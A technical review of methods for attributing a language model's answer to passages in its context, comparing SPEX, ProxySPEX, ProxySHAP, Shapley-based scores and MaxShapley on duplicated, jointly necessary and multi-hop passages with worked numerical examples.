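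A high direct subset rate is weaker evidence than it seems, because single inputs always count as 1 when the constant is in the top K. If the top 100 coefficients were the constant, 79 single words and 20 pairs containing none of those words, the rate would be 80 per cent even though none of the pairs fit the assumption. The staircase rate is better evidence. It would also be 80 per cent in this case, and its measured value is well above that.

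The measurement method may also have favoured hierarchy. Butler and colleagues took the coefficients from SPEX, which tolerates fewer sign errors for larger sets and can't decode sets of more than five. It could therefore miss a large interaction that has no large subsets. This could have happened only to a limited extent, because they ran SPEX until its R² exceeded 0.9.

More importantly, neither task involved answering questions from a context, and DistilBERT and CLIP are small models that don't write answers. It is therefore uncertain how often the assumption holds for sentences in a long prompt, though the structure of duplicated and multi-hop passages gives some reason to expect that it does.

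### Duplicates and jointly necessary passages

Perfect duplicates and jointly necessary passages are perfectly hierarchical. Apart from the constant, every subset of the group has a Fourier coefficient of the same size, so all three rates equal 1 when the top K contains the whole group. The running example is also perfectly hierarchical, since none of its eight coefficients is zero. (Hierarchy depends on the expansion. In the Möbius expansion, an answer that needs five passages has a single term and no smaller ones.)

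In a parity pattern, by contrast, either of two passages supports the answer alone, but the support disappears when both are present. The only nonzero Fourier coefficients are then those of the constant term and the pair. Splitting the masks on either passage leaves the average of f at 1/2 in both halves, so neither split looks useful. It is hard to think of retrieved documents that behave like this.

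Butler and colleagues confirmed the weakness with artificial functions. Boosted trees predicted poorly when only ten random sets of five inputs each had coefficients. When every subset of those sets also had a coefficient, the trees predicted better than LASSO, a neural network or a random forest, which averages separate trees instead of fitting each one to the errors of those before it.

Large groups are still hard to find, even with hierarchy. For k perfect duplicates, the first split on one of the copies removes 1/(2^k − 1) of the variance of f. This is easy to detect for two or three copies but not for ten. The table assumes that there are 1,329 masks, the smallest number Butler and colleagues would use for 100 passages, and that nothing else affects f.

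| Copies | Variance removed by the first split | Masks that remove every copy |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 332 |
| 3 | 14% | 166 |
| 5 | 3.2% | 42 |
| 7 | 0.8% | 10 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 1.3 |

Irrelevant passages also appear, by chance, to remove some variance. With this many masks, the largest apparent reduction among 95 of them would be about 0.5 per cent. Each copy in a group of five should remove noticeably more than that, but each copy in a group of ten would not. Four times as many masks would lower the largest chance reduction to about 0.13 per cent, which is still more than one of ten copies would remove.

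If the first split finds a copy, the rest of the search gets easier, because the remaining copies form a smaller group of duplicates among the masks that remove the first. With five copies, successive splits explain 3, 7, 14, 33 and finally 100 per cent of the variance left in the branch. However, the number of masks halves each time, so the last prediction is based on the 42 masks that remove every copy. The same numbers apply to five jointly necessary passages if the masks keep the passages instead of removing them.

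The 95 per cent cutoff can also remove the effect of duplicated passages from the surrogate. Suppose five copies together raise f by 1, and a separate passage with no duplicate raises it by 1.6. The separate passage accounts for 95.5 per cent of the variance, not counting the constant. Even if the trees describe f perfectly, the rule keeps that passage's coefficient and drops all 31 that belong to the copies. The surrogate then has an R² of 0.955 but shows no effect from the copies, whereas a linear surrogate without a penalty would give each copy a weight of 0.0625. Raising the cutoff to 99 per cent would keep most of the copies' coefficients in this example, but would also keep more small, unreliable terms when the data are noisy.

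### Accuracy at equal numbers of model runs

Butler and colleagues compared ProxySPEX with SPEX and with LASSO, which had one weight per input and no interactions. One of their four tasks used 50 HotpotQA questions with contexts of 64 to 128 sentences. The model is given as Llama-3.1-8B in the main text but as the smaller Llama-3.2-3B in the appendix. They measured R² on 1,000 fresh masks.

They set the number of model runs to

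α · n · log₂(n)

where n is the number of passages and α ranges from 2 to 8. For 100 passages, this is about 1,300 to 5,300 runs.

ProxySPEX improved R² over LASSO by 15 to 25 per cent. SPEX caught up with LASSO only near the largest number of runs tested, because with fewer runs its masks provide too few bins. If SPEX uses 41 versions of each of its three sets of masks, as its published settings imply for 100 passages, 1,300 runs are enough for only 8 bins per set, and 5,300 runs for 32. Many large coefficients then share a bin, and SPEX can't decode them.

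Kang and colleagues used tens of thousands of masks when they measured SPEX's advantage over linear surrogates. With only a few thousand masks, a linear surrogate may be more accurate than SPEX, even when the passages interact.

The claim that ProxySPEX needs a tenth of the runs comes from comparisons on the film reviews and photographs. According to a conference poster by Butler and colleagues, it matched the R² of SPEX with 8.6 to 12.8 times fewer runs on the reviews and 6.7 to 9.0 times fewer on the photographs. Total time fell by less, by a factor of about three for the reviews and five for the photographs, because DistilBERT and CLIP run quickly and fitting the trees therefore takes up a larger share of the time. With a large language model, the time saved should be closer to the saving in runs.

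On the same two tasks, about 200 coefficients were enough for nearly full accuracy. The surrogate therefore takes little storage and compute, but 200 interactions are still far too many to show a reader.

The HotpotQA results have the same limitations as those for SPEX, including the unknown-word markers, the ceiling on the log-probability scale and the missing comparison with a pairwise regression.

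### Budgets as small as ContextCite's

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite with 32 to 256 masks. For 100 passages, the smallest budget in the ProxySPEX comparison is five times the upper end of that range, and 256 masks would correspond to α = 0.39. The HotpotQA results therefore don't show whether trees would beat a linear surrogate at ContextCite's usual budgets. With so few masks, errors in estimating the interactions could easily outweigh the benefit of including them.

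On their poster, Butler and colleagues report that ProxySPEX identified more of the ten inputs with the highest Shapley scores than Kernel SHAP did in tests with α between 0.25 and 1. For a photograph and caption with 72 inputs, α = 0.25 means only about 110 runs. This is indirect evidence about ContextCite, because Kernel SHAP weights masks differently and has no LASSO penalty to remove irrelevant inputs, so ContextCite might have done better than Kernel SHAP.

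Butler and colleagues also applied ProxySPEX to CIFAR-10, a set of small labelled photographs, to find which training images influenced a classifier's predictions. Here, each mask specifies which of the 50,000 images the classifier trains on. They used results from 300,000 training runs, which corresponds to α = 0.38. For many test images, the redundant pairs they found were visibly similar photographs.

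Among training images from the same class as the test image, they label the pair with the most negative Möbius coefficient as redundant and the pair with the most positive as synergistic, meaning that the images have more effect together than separately. They call this rule a heuristic and point out a case where it labelled redundant bird photographs as synergistic. Applied to triples, the rule would label even three perfect duplicates as synergistic, because their coefficient is −1 for each pair but +1 for all three.

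It makes sense for a user with a few hundred ContextCite runs to fit both surrogates and compare their R² on held-out masks, which requires no further model runs. If the trees do worse, the linear surrogate is the better predictor with that many runs, but the passages' effects aren't necessarily additive. The trees may become the better predictor with more masks.

### A comparison by another group

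Thies and colleagues proposed a variant called ProxySHAP in May 2026. Like ProxySPEX, it fits boosted trees to random masks, but it calculates Shapley or Banzhaf interactions directly from the trees. ProxySPEX first extracts Fourier coefficients, and a tree of depth d can have up to 4^d of them. The direct calculation was between 2 and more than 10,000 times faster in most tests, and it requires no cutoff.

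ProxySHAP can also correct for the trees' error. Since f is the sum of the trees' prediction and this error, each interaction in f is the sum of the interaction in the trees and the interaction in the error. ProxySHAP computes the first exactly and estimates the second from the same masks. This correction worked well for single inputs but often made larger interactions less accurate, because the estimates of the error's interactions were too noisy. For Banzhaf interactions between pairs, the correction stopped helping at about 35 inputs even with 35,000 masks, so it is unlikely to help with a context of 100 passages.

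Across 54 datasets, ProxySHAP estimated interactions more accurately than ProxySPEX, sometimes by several orders of magnitude. Much of the difference seems to come from ProxySPEX's cutoff, which sets the share of the sum of squares it keeps. When Thies and colleagues raised this share towards 100 per cent, ProxySPEX's results approached those of ProxySHAP. On one dataset, even a cutoff of 99.9 per cent discarded more than 48 per cent of the coefficients.

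The comparison was not entirely fair to ProxySPEX. Thies and colleagues gave both methods the same untuned set of 100 trees, while Butler and colleagues used at least 500 and chose the settings by cross-validation. More trees might not have changed the outcome, though. In separate tests with 10 to 200 trees, ProxySHAP improved with more trees, while ProxySPEX gained little.

Most of these datasets are also unlike a long prompt. Many are tables, and the model being explained was often a set of boosted trees, which favours tree-based methods. Thies and colleagues could compute the correct interactions for models without a special structure only when there were up to 25 inputs. The test closest to a long context used CLIP on image–caption pairs with about 60 to 72 inputs. ProxySHAP without the correction again did better than ProxySPEX, this time on measures that compare an explanation with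 the model's actual output.

A regression with interaction terms was also competitive with the trees and sometimes beat them, particularly for pairs. It became impractical with many inputs or with interactions among more than two of them. Its results on pairs make the missing pairwise comparison on HotpotQA more important, since 100 sentences are few enough for such a regression.

The best tree depth increased with the number of masks, and tuning for large inputs often selected about 2,000 trees of depth 3. That depth suits contexts in which passages interact in pairs or triples, but with five perfect duplicates, trees of depth 3 can't reach an R² above 0.81. Settings tuned for average accuracy may therefore be poor for finding repeated information.

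SPEX and ProxySPEX are available in shapiq, an open-source Python library. By default, shapiq's version of ProxySPEX reports interactions among at most two inputs. In the running example, this would omit the three-way term even if the trees had found it.

### Follow-up tests and cheaper models

SPEX explained GPT-4o mini's errors on the trolley problem by an interaction among both uses of "trolley" and the words "pulling" and "lever". *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* (Butler, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reports a follow-up. Replacing "trolley" with words such as "tram" made little difference to the errors, but replacing all four words with synonyms reduced the error rate to nearly zero.

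This is good evidence that SPEX found words that mattered, but weaker evidence of an interaction, because the paper doesn't report what happened when only "pulling" and "lever" were replaced. If that had been enough to correct the answer, replacing the uses of "trolley" would have been unnecessary. Testing all 16 combinations of original words and synonyms would show whether the words interacted.

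Another way to reduce the cost is to run the masks on a cheaper language model. *Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability* (2026) reports explanations with over 90 per cent fidelity at 9.5 per cent of the expensive model's cost. Its method first checks statistically whether the two models behave alike near the input. Combining this with ProxySPEX would reduce both the number of runs and the cost of each.

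The check is essential for context attribution because two models can give the same answer while relying on different passages, for instance when only one of them learned the director's birthplace in training. When Lou and colleagues compared pairs of models on the same prompts, most interactions appeared in only one of the two. One can detect such differences by running a few dozen of the same masks on both models and comparing how f changes.

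## From interactions to an explanation of the answer

A fitted surrogate with interactions is a list of signed terms. SPEX kept an average of 73 terms for long HotpotQA contexts, and ProxySPEX needed about 200 on other tasks. Butler and colleagues concede that interactions are "more difficult to parse than marginal alternatives", which are scores for single inputs. A program can turn the list into a score for each passage, a set of passages to remove, or a statement such as "B, and either A or A′". These outputs suit different purposes, and the passage scores discard the most information.

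### One score per passage

Shapley scores follow directly from the Möbius expansion. One divides each coefficient a(S) equally among the passages in S, then adds up each passage's shares:

φᵢ = Σ_{S ∋ i} a(S) / |S|

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn credit this observation to Harsanyi (1963) and cite a proof that no other linear scoring rule splits every term equally. In the running example, f = AB + A′B − AA′B. Passage B gets 1/2 + 1/2 − 1/3 = 2/3, while A and A′ get 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6 each. These scores sum to 1, the difference in f between the full and empty contexts, whereas the linear weights of 0.75, 0.25 and 0.25 sum to 1.25.

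Lundstrom and Razaviyayn consider equal shares too crude for inputs that vary continuously. If a model's output is x₁¹⁰⁰x₂, each input gets half the credit, although the output is far more sensitive to x₁. The objection doesn't apply to masks, because their entries are 0 or 1 and don't change when raised to a positive power.

A program can also compute Shapley scores from Fourier coefficients, using a formula that Butler and colleagues list:

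φᵢ = −2 Σ F(S) / |S|, summed over the sets S of odd size that contain i

For B, this gives −2(−3/8 + 1/24) = 2/3, as before. The formula omits pairs and other sets of even size, so adding pair terms to a linear surrogate leaves its Shapley scores unchanged. The best pairwise surrogate for the running example still gives 0.75, 0.25 and 0.25. The scores change to 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6 only when the three-way term is added.

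The formula also explains why Shapley scores can't distinguish redundancy from joint necessity. Apart from the constant, the Fourier coefficients of the two patterns differ only in sign, and only for even-sized sets, which the formula leaves out.

The same result follows without any expansion for any scoring rule that gives interchangeable passages equal scores and whose scores sum to the total effect. In both patterns, the k passages are interchangeable and the total effect is 1, so each passage gets 1/k.

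Shapley scores can also fail to distinguish mixed patterns. If B alone is enough for the answer, and so are A and A′ together, the scores are again 2/3 for B and 1/6 each for A and A′.

Leave-one-out scores distinguish the two simple patterns by giving 0 to each duplicate and 1 to each jointly necessary passage. But they also give 0 to irrelevant passages, and they don't sum to the total effect. Any linear rule unavoidably loses some information, because three passages have seven non-empty combinations, and three scores can't preserve seven independent values.

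### Whether copies should share the credit

The case for sharing credit is strongest when the scores determine payments. If two publishers supply the same fact and either page would have been enough, neither would be paid under leave-one-out. With Shapley scores, both receive the same amount, and the payments add up to a fixed budget.

Splitting credit among redundant passages can mislead a reader who wants to know why the model gave its answer. If ten documents state the decisive fact, each gets a score of 0.1, and a passage that adds only 0.2 to f ranks above each of them. The reader needs to know that the ten documents together account for most of the answer.

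This could affect conclusions about retrieval systems. In *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations*, Randl, Rocchietti and colleagues (2026) estimated Shapley scores for retrieved documents and compared them with the search system's ranking. The document that the search system ranked first was not among the three with the highest Shapley scores for 16 to 77.5 per cent of questions, depending on the models and dataset. They interpret this as the model largely ignoring the document. But they also note that retrieved documents often overlap, so in some of these cases the document could instead have scored lower because it shared credit with duplicates.

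Their measure of agreement between the two rankings counts a document as relevant if its share of the positive credit exceeds 1.5 divided by the number of documents. With ten documents, the cutoff is 0.15. If seven of them state the only fact needed, each has a share of 0.143, so none counts as relevant.

Equal sharing also rewards copying if it is used to set payments. Suppose one publisher writes a page and another posts nine copies of it. Each page gets a tenth of the credit, so the copier earns 90 per cent of the payment. To prevent this, one could treat all pages from the same owner as one passage, or divide credit between groups of copies before dividing it within them. In the running example, dividing by group gives B 1/2 and each statement of the birthplace 1/4, so B no longer gains credit because the other fact appears twice.

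### MaxShapley

In *MAXSHAPLEY*, Patel, Zhou and Fanti (2025) propose a method for dividing credit among the sources of an AI search engine's answer, with payments to publishers in mind. It does not delete any passages. A language model splits the answer into key points and removes repeated ones. It then rates how well each source supports each key point. The value of a set of sources I is

U(I) = Σⱼ wⱼ max_{i ∈ I} vᵢⱼ

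where vᵢⱼ is the support that source i gives key point j, and wⱼ is the weight of that key point. Only the best available source counts for each point. In their tests, Patel and colleagues give all key points the same weight.

This formula makes exact Shapley scores easy to compute. For one key point, sort the m sources from lowest to highest support, so that v₁ ≤ v₂ ≤ … ≤ v_m, and set v₀ = 0. The source in position r gets

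φᵣ = Σ_{l=1..r} (v_l − v_{l−1}) / (m − l + 1)

Suppose three sources have support of 0.3, 0.6 and 1. All three provide the first 0.3, so each gets 0.1. The two stronger sources share the next 0.3 and get another 0.15 each. The strongest source alone provides the last 0.4. The scores are 0.1, 0.25 and 0.65. A source's final score is the weighted sum of its scores over all key points.

Patel and colleagues tested MaxShapley on 100 questions from HotpotQA, 100 from MuSiQue and 95 from MS MARCO, a set of search queries, with six sources per question. Two people relabelled which sources were relevant. The main measure was the Jaccard index, which compares the sources labelled relevant with an equal number of top-scoring sources and divides the number in both sets by the number in either. On MuSiQue with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano, MaxShapley scored 0.88 while processing 5.4 per cent as much text as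 an exact Shapley calculation. Kernel SHAP needed about 15 times as much text as MaxShapley for a similar result.

The exact calculation had the model answer again from every subset of sources, and a language model graded each new answer. The exact calculation's rankings correlated fairly well with MaxShapley's on HotpotQA and MuSiQue (Kendall correlation above 0.5) and less well on MS MARCO. But the grades were unreliable. In one case, two answers with the same meaning received average grades of 0.3 and 1.0. MaxShapley avoids this problem by grading how well each source supports a single point instead of repeatedly grading whole answers.

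Neither comparison shows whether the original answer depended on the sources. The human labels describe relevance, and the exact calculation measures the quality of new answers. MaxShapley would credit a page that states a fact correctly even if the model had learned the fact in training and would have given the same answer without the page. This may be acceptable for deciding how to pay publishers, but it doesn't help someone trace the source of an error.

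The formula also cannot represent joint necessity within a key point. For example, if the key point is that the film's director was born in Lyon, the judge may rate A and B at 0.5 each because each gives half the needed information. The formula still scores the pair at only 0.5, as if they were duplicates. The method works better if the judge splits the point into the director's name and the director's birthplace. The scores therefore depend on how the answer is phrased and how the judge divides it.

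Patel and colleagues acknowledge that a second source can be valuable as independent confirmation. They suggest an extension in which t sources that each fully support a point are worth 1 + λ(t − 1) in total, with λ between 0 and 1. At λ = 0.5, two such sources would get 0.75 each instead of 0.5. They warn that this would also reward copies, so a system might first have to group or remove them. They did not test either idea.

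### Shapley scores on redundant and complementary documents

Nematov, Kalai and colleagues (2025), in *Source Attribution in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested deletion-based scores more directly. They recorded the log-probability of the original answer and compared exact Shapley scores with several approximations, ContextCite, and leave-one-out. They used 100 questions each from Natural Questions and BioASQ, a biomedical dataset. Every question had only ten documents, five of them relevant, so they could run the model on all 1,024 subsets.

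Kernel SHAP came closest to the exact scores, followed by ContextCite. Nematov and colleagues then searched exhaustively for the k documents that lowered the log-probability most when removed together, and counted how many of them each method ranked in its top k. The table gives the results on Natural Questions as ranges over three models.

| Method | Correct share, k = 2 | Correct share, k = 5 |
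|---|---|---|
| Exact Shapley | 0.73–0.80 | 0.74–0.78 |
| ContextCite, 100 masks | 0.75–0.82 | 0.73–0.77 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.57–0.62 | 0.59–0.61 |
| Random choice | 0.20 | 0.50 |

ContextCite did about as well as exact Shapley scores with a tenth of the model runs. Leave-one-out was barely better than chance at k = 5. Even the exact scores missed about a quarter of the documents, so estimating each document's score more accurately would not eliminate these misses. Nematov and colleagues attribute them to dependencies between documents.

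To study those dependencies, they wrote 20 questions about fictional subjects for each of three patterns: redundancy, complementarity and synergy, which here means joint necessity. They put the two relevant documents before eight irrelevant ones, then repeated each test with the relevant two swapped. The evaluation was mostly qualitative.

When two documents were near-duplicates, the first consistently scored higher. Nematov and colleagues call this position bias, but their example suggests a simpler explanation. One document describes a greeting as touching elbows, and the other calls it the elbow-touch greeting. The model copied the wording of whichever came first, and f measured the probability of that exact wording. The two documents were therefore not interchangeable, and the first was correctly scored higher. Swapping the documents while keeping the answer's wording fixed would test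 this explanation.

Randl and colleagues, by contrast, found no general preference for earlier documents when they shuffled short contexts. The two findings are compatible, because position could affect which of two equivalent documents the model copies without mattering for documents with different content.

All the methods identified both documents when they were complementary, with each supplying a separate part of the answer. Nematov and colleagues add that the documents' utility values alone cannot distinguish this case from duplication, which is true if one looks at each document separately. But removing both documents together does distinguish the two cases, because complementary documents have roughly additive effects on the log-probability, while duplicates have a strong negative interaction.

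In the multi-hop questions, every method gave most of the credit to the document containing the final answer. Nematov and colleagues conclude that the methods undervalue the other document. But if neither document had any effect without the other, their exact Shapley scores would be equal, so the unequal scores show that the document with the answer helped by itself. In their example, the question is what salary a planet's most popular actor earns. One document names her as the most popular, and the other gives her salary and calls her one of the highest earners. If no other document mentions a salary, the model can guess the answer from the salary document alone. The lower score for the first document may therefore describe the model correctly, even though the question was meant to require both.

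### Choosing passages to remove together

Removing the passages with the highest scores can fail to overturn an answer, even when removing a different set of the same size would. Suppose f rises by 1 if at least one of four duplicate passages is present, and by 0.2 if an unrelated passage C is present. Each duplicate has a linear weight of 0.125, so C ranks first. The top four passages are therefore C and three duplicates, and removing them does not change the answer because the fourth duplicate remains.

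| Passages removed | Fall predicted by linear surrogate | Fall predicted by pairwise surrogate | True fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| C and three duplicates | 0.575 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| All four duplicates | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The pairwise surrogate picks the right set, although it predicts only half of the true fall. Ranking by Shapley scores also works here, since each duplicate gets 0.25. With six duplicates the ranking would fail, because each would get 0.167 and C would rank first again.

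With many passages, comparing every set is impractical. There are about 75 million ways to choose five passages out of 100. Butler and colleagues instead turn the choice into an integer program, a type of optimisation problem for which efficient solvers exist. They first convert the surrogate to Möbius form. For every set R in the expansion, a variable y_R equals 1 if the context keeps all of R and 0 otherwise. To find the r passages whose removal lowers the prediction most, the solver minimises

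Σ_R a(R) y_R

under three constraints:

- y_R ≤ y_Q for every subset Q of R, so a set can count as kept only if all its subsets do;
- Σ_{i ∈ R} yᵢ ≤ |R| − 1 + y_R, so a set must count as kept if all its passages are;
- Σᵢ yᵢ = d − r, so exactly r passages are missing.

Butler and colleagues count changes in either direction, so the solver must look for the highest prediction as well as the lowest. A user who wants to know what supports the answer needs only the lowest prediction. The surrogate has few terms, so solving the program takes little time compared with running the language model.

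Butler and colleagues tested this with about 5,300 masks per 100 inputs. Removing the inputs chosen with ProxySPEX changed the output over 20 per cent more than removing those with the largest LASSO weights. They also used the same program to choose which attention heads (small components inside a language model) to keep when switching off the rest. The resulting models were more accurate on new history questions than models whose heads were chosen with LASSO or by taking the best of 5,000 random selections.

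An optimiser tends to select sets of passages whose effect the surrogate overestimates. The surrogate also predicts the result of removing a few passages from the full context, which random masks almost never test. Running the model once more without the chosen passages shows their actual effect.

### Smallest sufficient and breaking sets

One can also look for important sets of passages by running the model directly, without fitting a surrogate. This requires a rule for deciding whether the answer is preserved, such as a minimum probability or the model giving the same answer again. A set is sufficient if the answer is preserved when the context contains only that set. A breaking set, sometimes called a necessary set, is one for which the answer is not preserved when all its passages are removed. In both cases, the interesting sets are those that contain no smaller set with the same property.

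In the running example, these sufficient sets are {A, B} and {A′, B}, and the breaking sets are {B} and {A, A′}. The sizes of the sets distinguish patterns that have the same Shapley scores, as the table shows for three interchangeable passages.

| Passages needed | Shapley score of each | Leave-one-out score of each | Size of sufficient sets | Size of breaking sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one | 1/3 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
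| Any two | 1/3 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| All three | 1/3 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

A simple search finds one breaking set with few model runs, provided that removing more passages never restores a lost answer. The search puts the passages in any order and finds the shortest opening stretch whose removal loses the answer. With 100 passages, repeated halving finds this stretch in about seven runs. The last passage in the stretch must belong to the breaking set, because removing only the passages before it does not lose the answer. The search keeps that passage out, repeats the process on the passages before it, and stops when the passages already left out are enough to lose the answer.

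The search would take about 36 runs to find five perfect duplicates and about 71 to find ten. SPEX uses over 31,000 runs for 100 passages and can't recover a group of ten. They differ because the search has to find only one set, while SPEX is meant to predict f for every mask. The same search finds a sufficient set if it keeps the opening stretch and removes everything else.

Each search returns a set from which no passage can be dropped, though a smaller such set may exist. In the running example, the search finds {B} if B comes first in the order and {A, A′} if B comes last. Repeating the search with different orders can find both sets. The result also depends on the threshold. If each copy adds confidence, a search with a strict threshold may return only some of the copies.

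The search assumes that removing passages can only hurt the answer, but this can fail when documents compete. In the earlier case, T contains the answer, R contains a rival answer, and the model needs B to choose between them. T alone is sufficient because R is also missing, yet removing only B from the full context loses the answer. If removing passages could only hurt, every breaking set would share a passage with every sufficient set. {B} and {T} share none, which is a sign that some other passage works against the answer. A user who saw only the sufficient set {T} would miss the role of B.

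### Statements about groups

Sufficient sets can be turned directly into readable statements. Factoring out the shared passage turns "A and B, or A′ and B" into "B, and either A or A′". A surrogate helps in choosing which passages to include. One can take the few passages that appear in its largest terms and run the model on every combination of them, keeping the rest of the prompt in place. Five passages require 32 runs. If the model still gives the answer with all five removed, the shortlist has left something out, perhaps another copy of one of the passages.

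In the surrogate, a negative pair term suggests that two passages are redundant, and a positive one suggests that they are jointly necessary. These signs are only a first guess. The output scale can create either one artificially, because probability has a ceiling or because the answer contains several statements.

Other passages can also reverse the sign. Suppose the model gives an answer once any two of three documents agree on it:

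f = m₁m₂ + m₁m₃ + m₂m₃ − 2m₁m₂m₃

Every pair has a Möbius coefficient of +1, which suggests joint necessity. Both documents are necessary when the third is missing, but either is enough when the third is present, so their interaction is then −1. The Fourier coefficient is zero because it averages over both cases. A user asking about the full prompt would need the −1. Measuring it takes four runs, all including the third document: one with both of the other documents, two with only one of them, and one with neither.

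The sign of a three-way Möbius term doesn't help, because it is positive for both patterns.

A change of expansion can make the list itself shorter. Butler and colleagues derive a formula for rewriting Fourier coefficients as OR terms, which count if the context keeps at least one passage from a set:

I_or(S) = −(−2)^|S| Σ_{R ⊇ S} (−1)^|R| F(R)

for every non-empty set S. Five duplicates then need one OR term instead of 31 Möbius terms, and a program can print whichever list is shorter without running the model again. The conversion multiplies errors by 2^|S|, so a large OR term needs checking. One can remove the whole group and see whether the answer disappears, then restore each member alone and see whether it returns.

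### Merging near-duplicates first

If A and A′ share a mask entry, the running example becomes a jointly necessary pair, B and the birthplace. Each gets a Shapley score of 1/2 and a linear weight of 1/2. The explanation can list A and A′ under the same heading.

Merging duplicates helps even when it is incomplete. Five separate duplicates have linear weights of 0.0625 each. If a program merges three of them and misses the other two, three entries remain, each with a weight of 0.25. It also takes fewer random masks to see what happens when all the copies are missing, because one mask in eight removes them all instead of one in 32.

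Matching passages by wording can merge ones that support different answers. For example, two biographies may be almost identical but give different birthplaces, Lyon and Lille. Removing them together could hide the effect of both.

The support ratings in MaxShapley offer another way to form groups. Sources that strongly support the same key point are likely substitutes, even if they word it differently. Patel and colleagues use the ratings only to divide credit, but a program could also use them to decide which passages to delete together. If removing a group changes the answer and removing any single member doesn't, the model relied on the shared information and the members can replace each other. If removing the group doesn't change the answer, the model may have already known the fact, or the judge may have missed another source.
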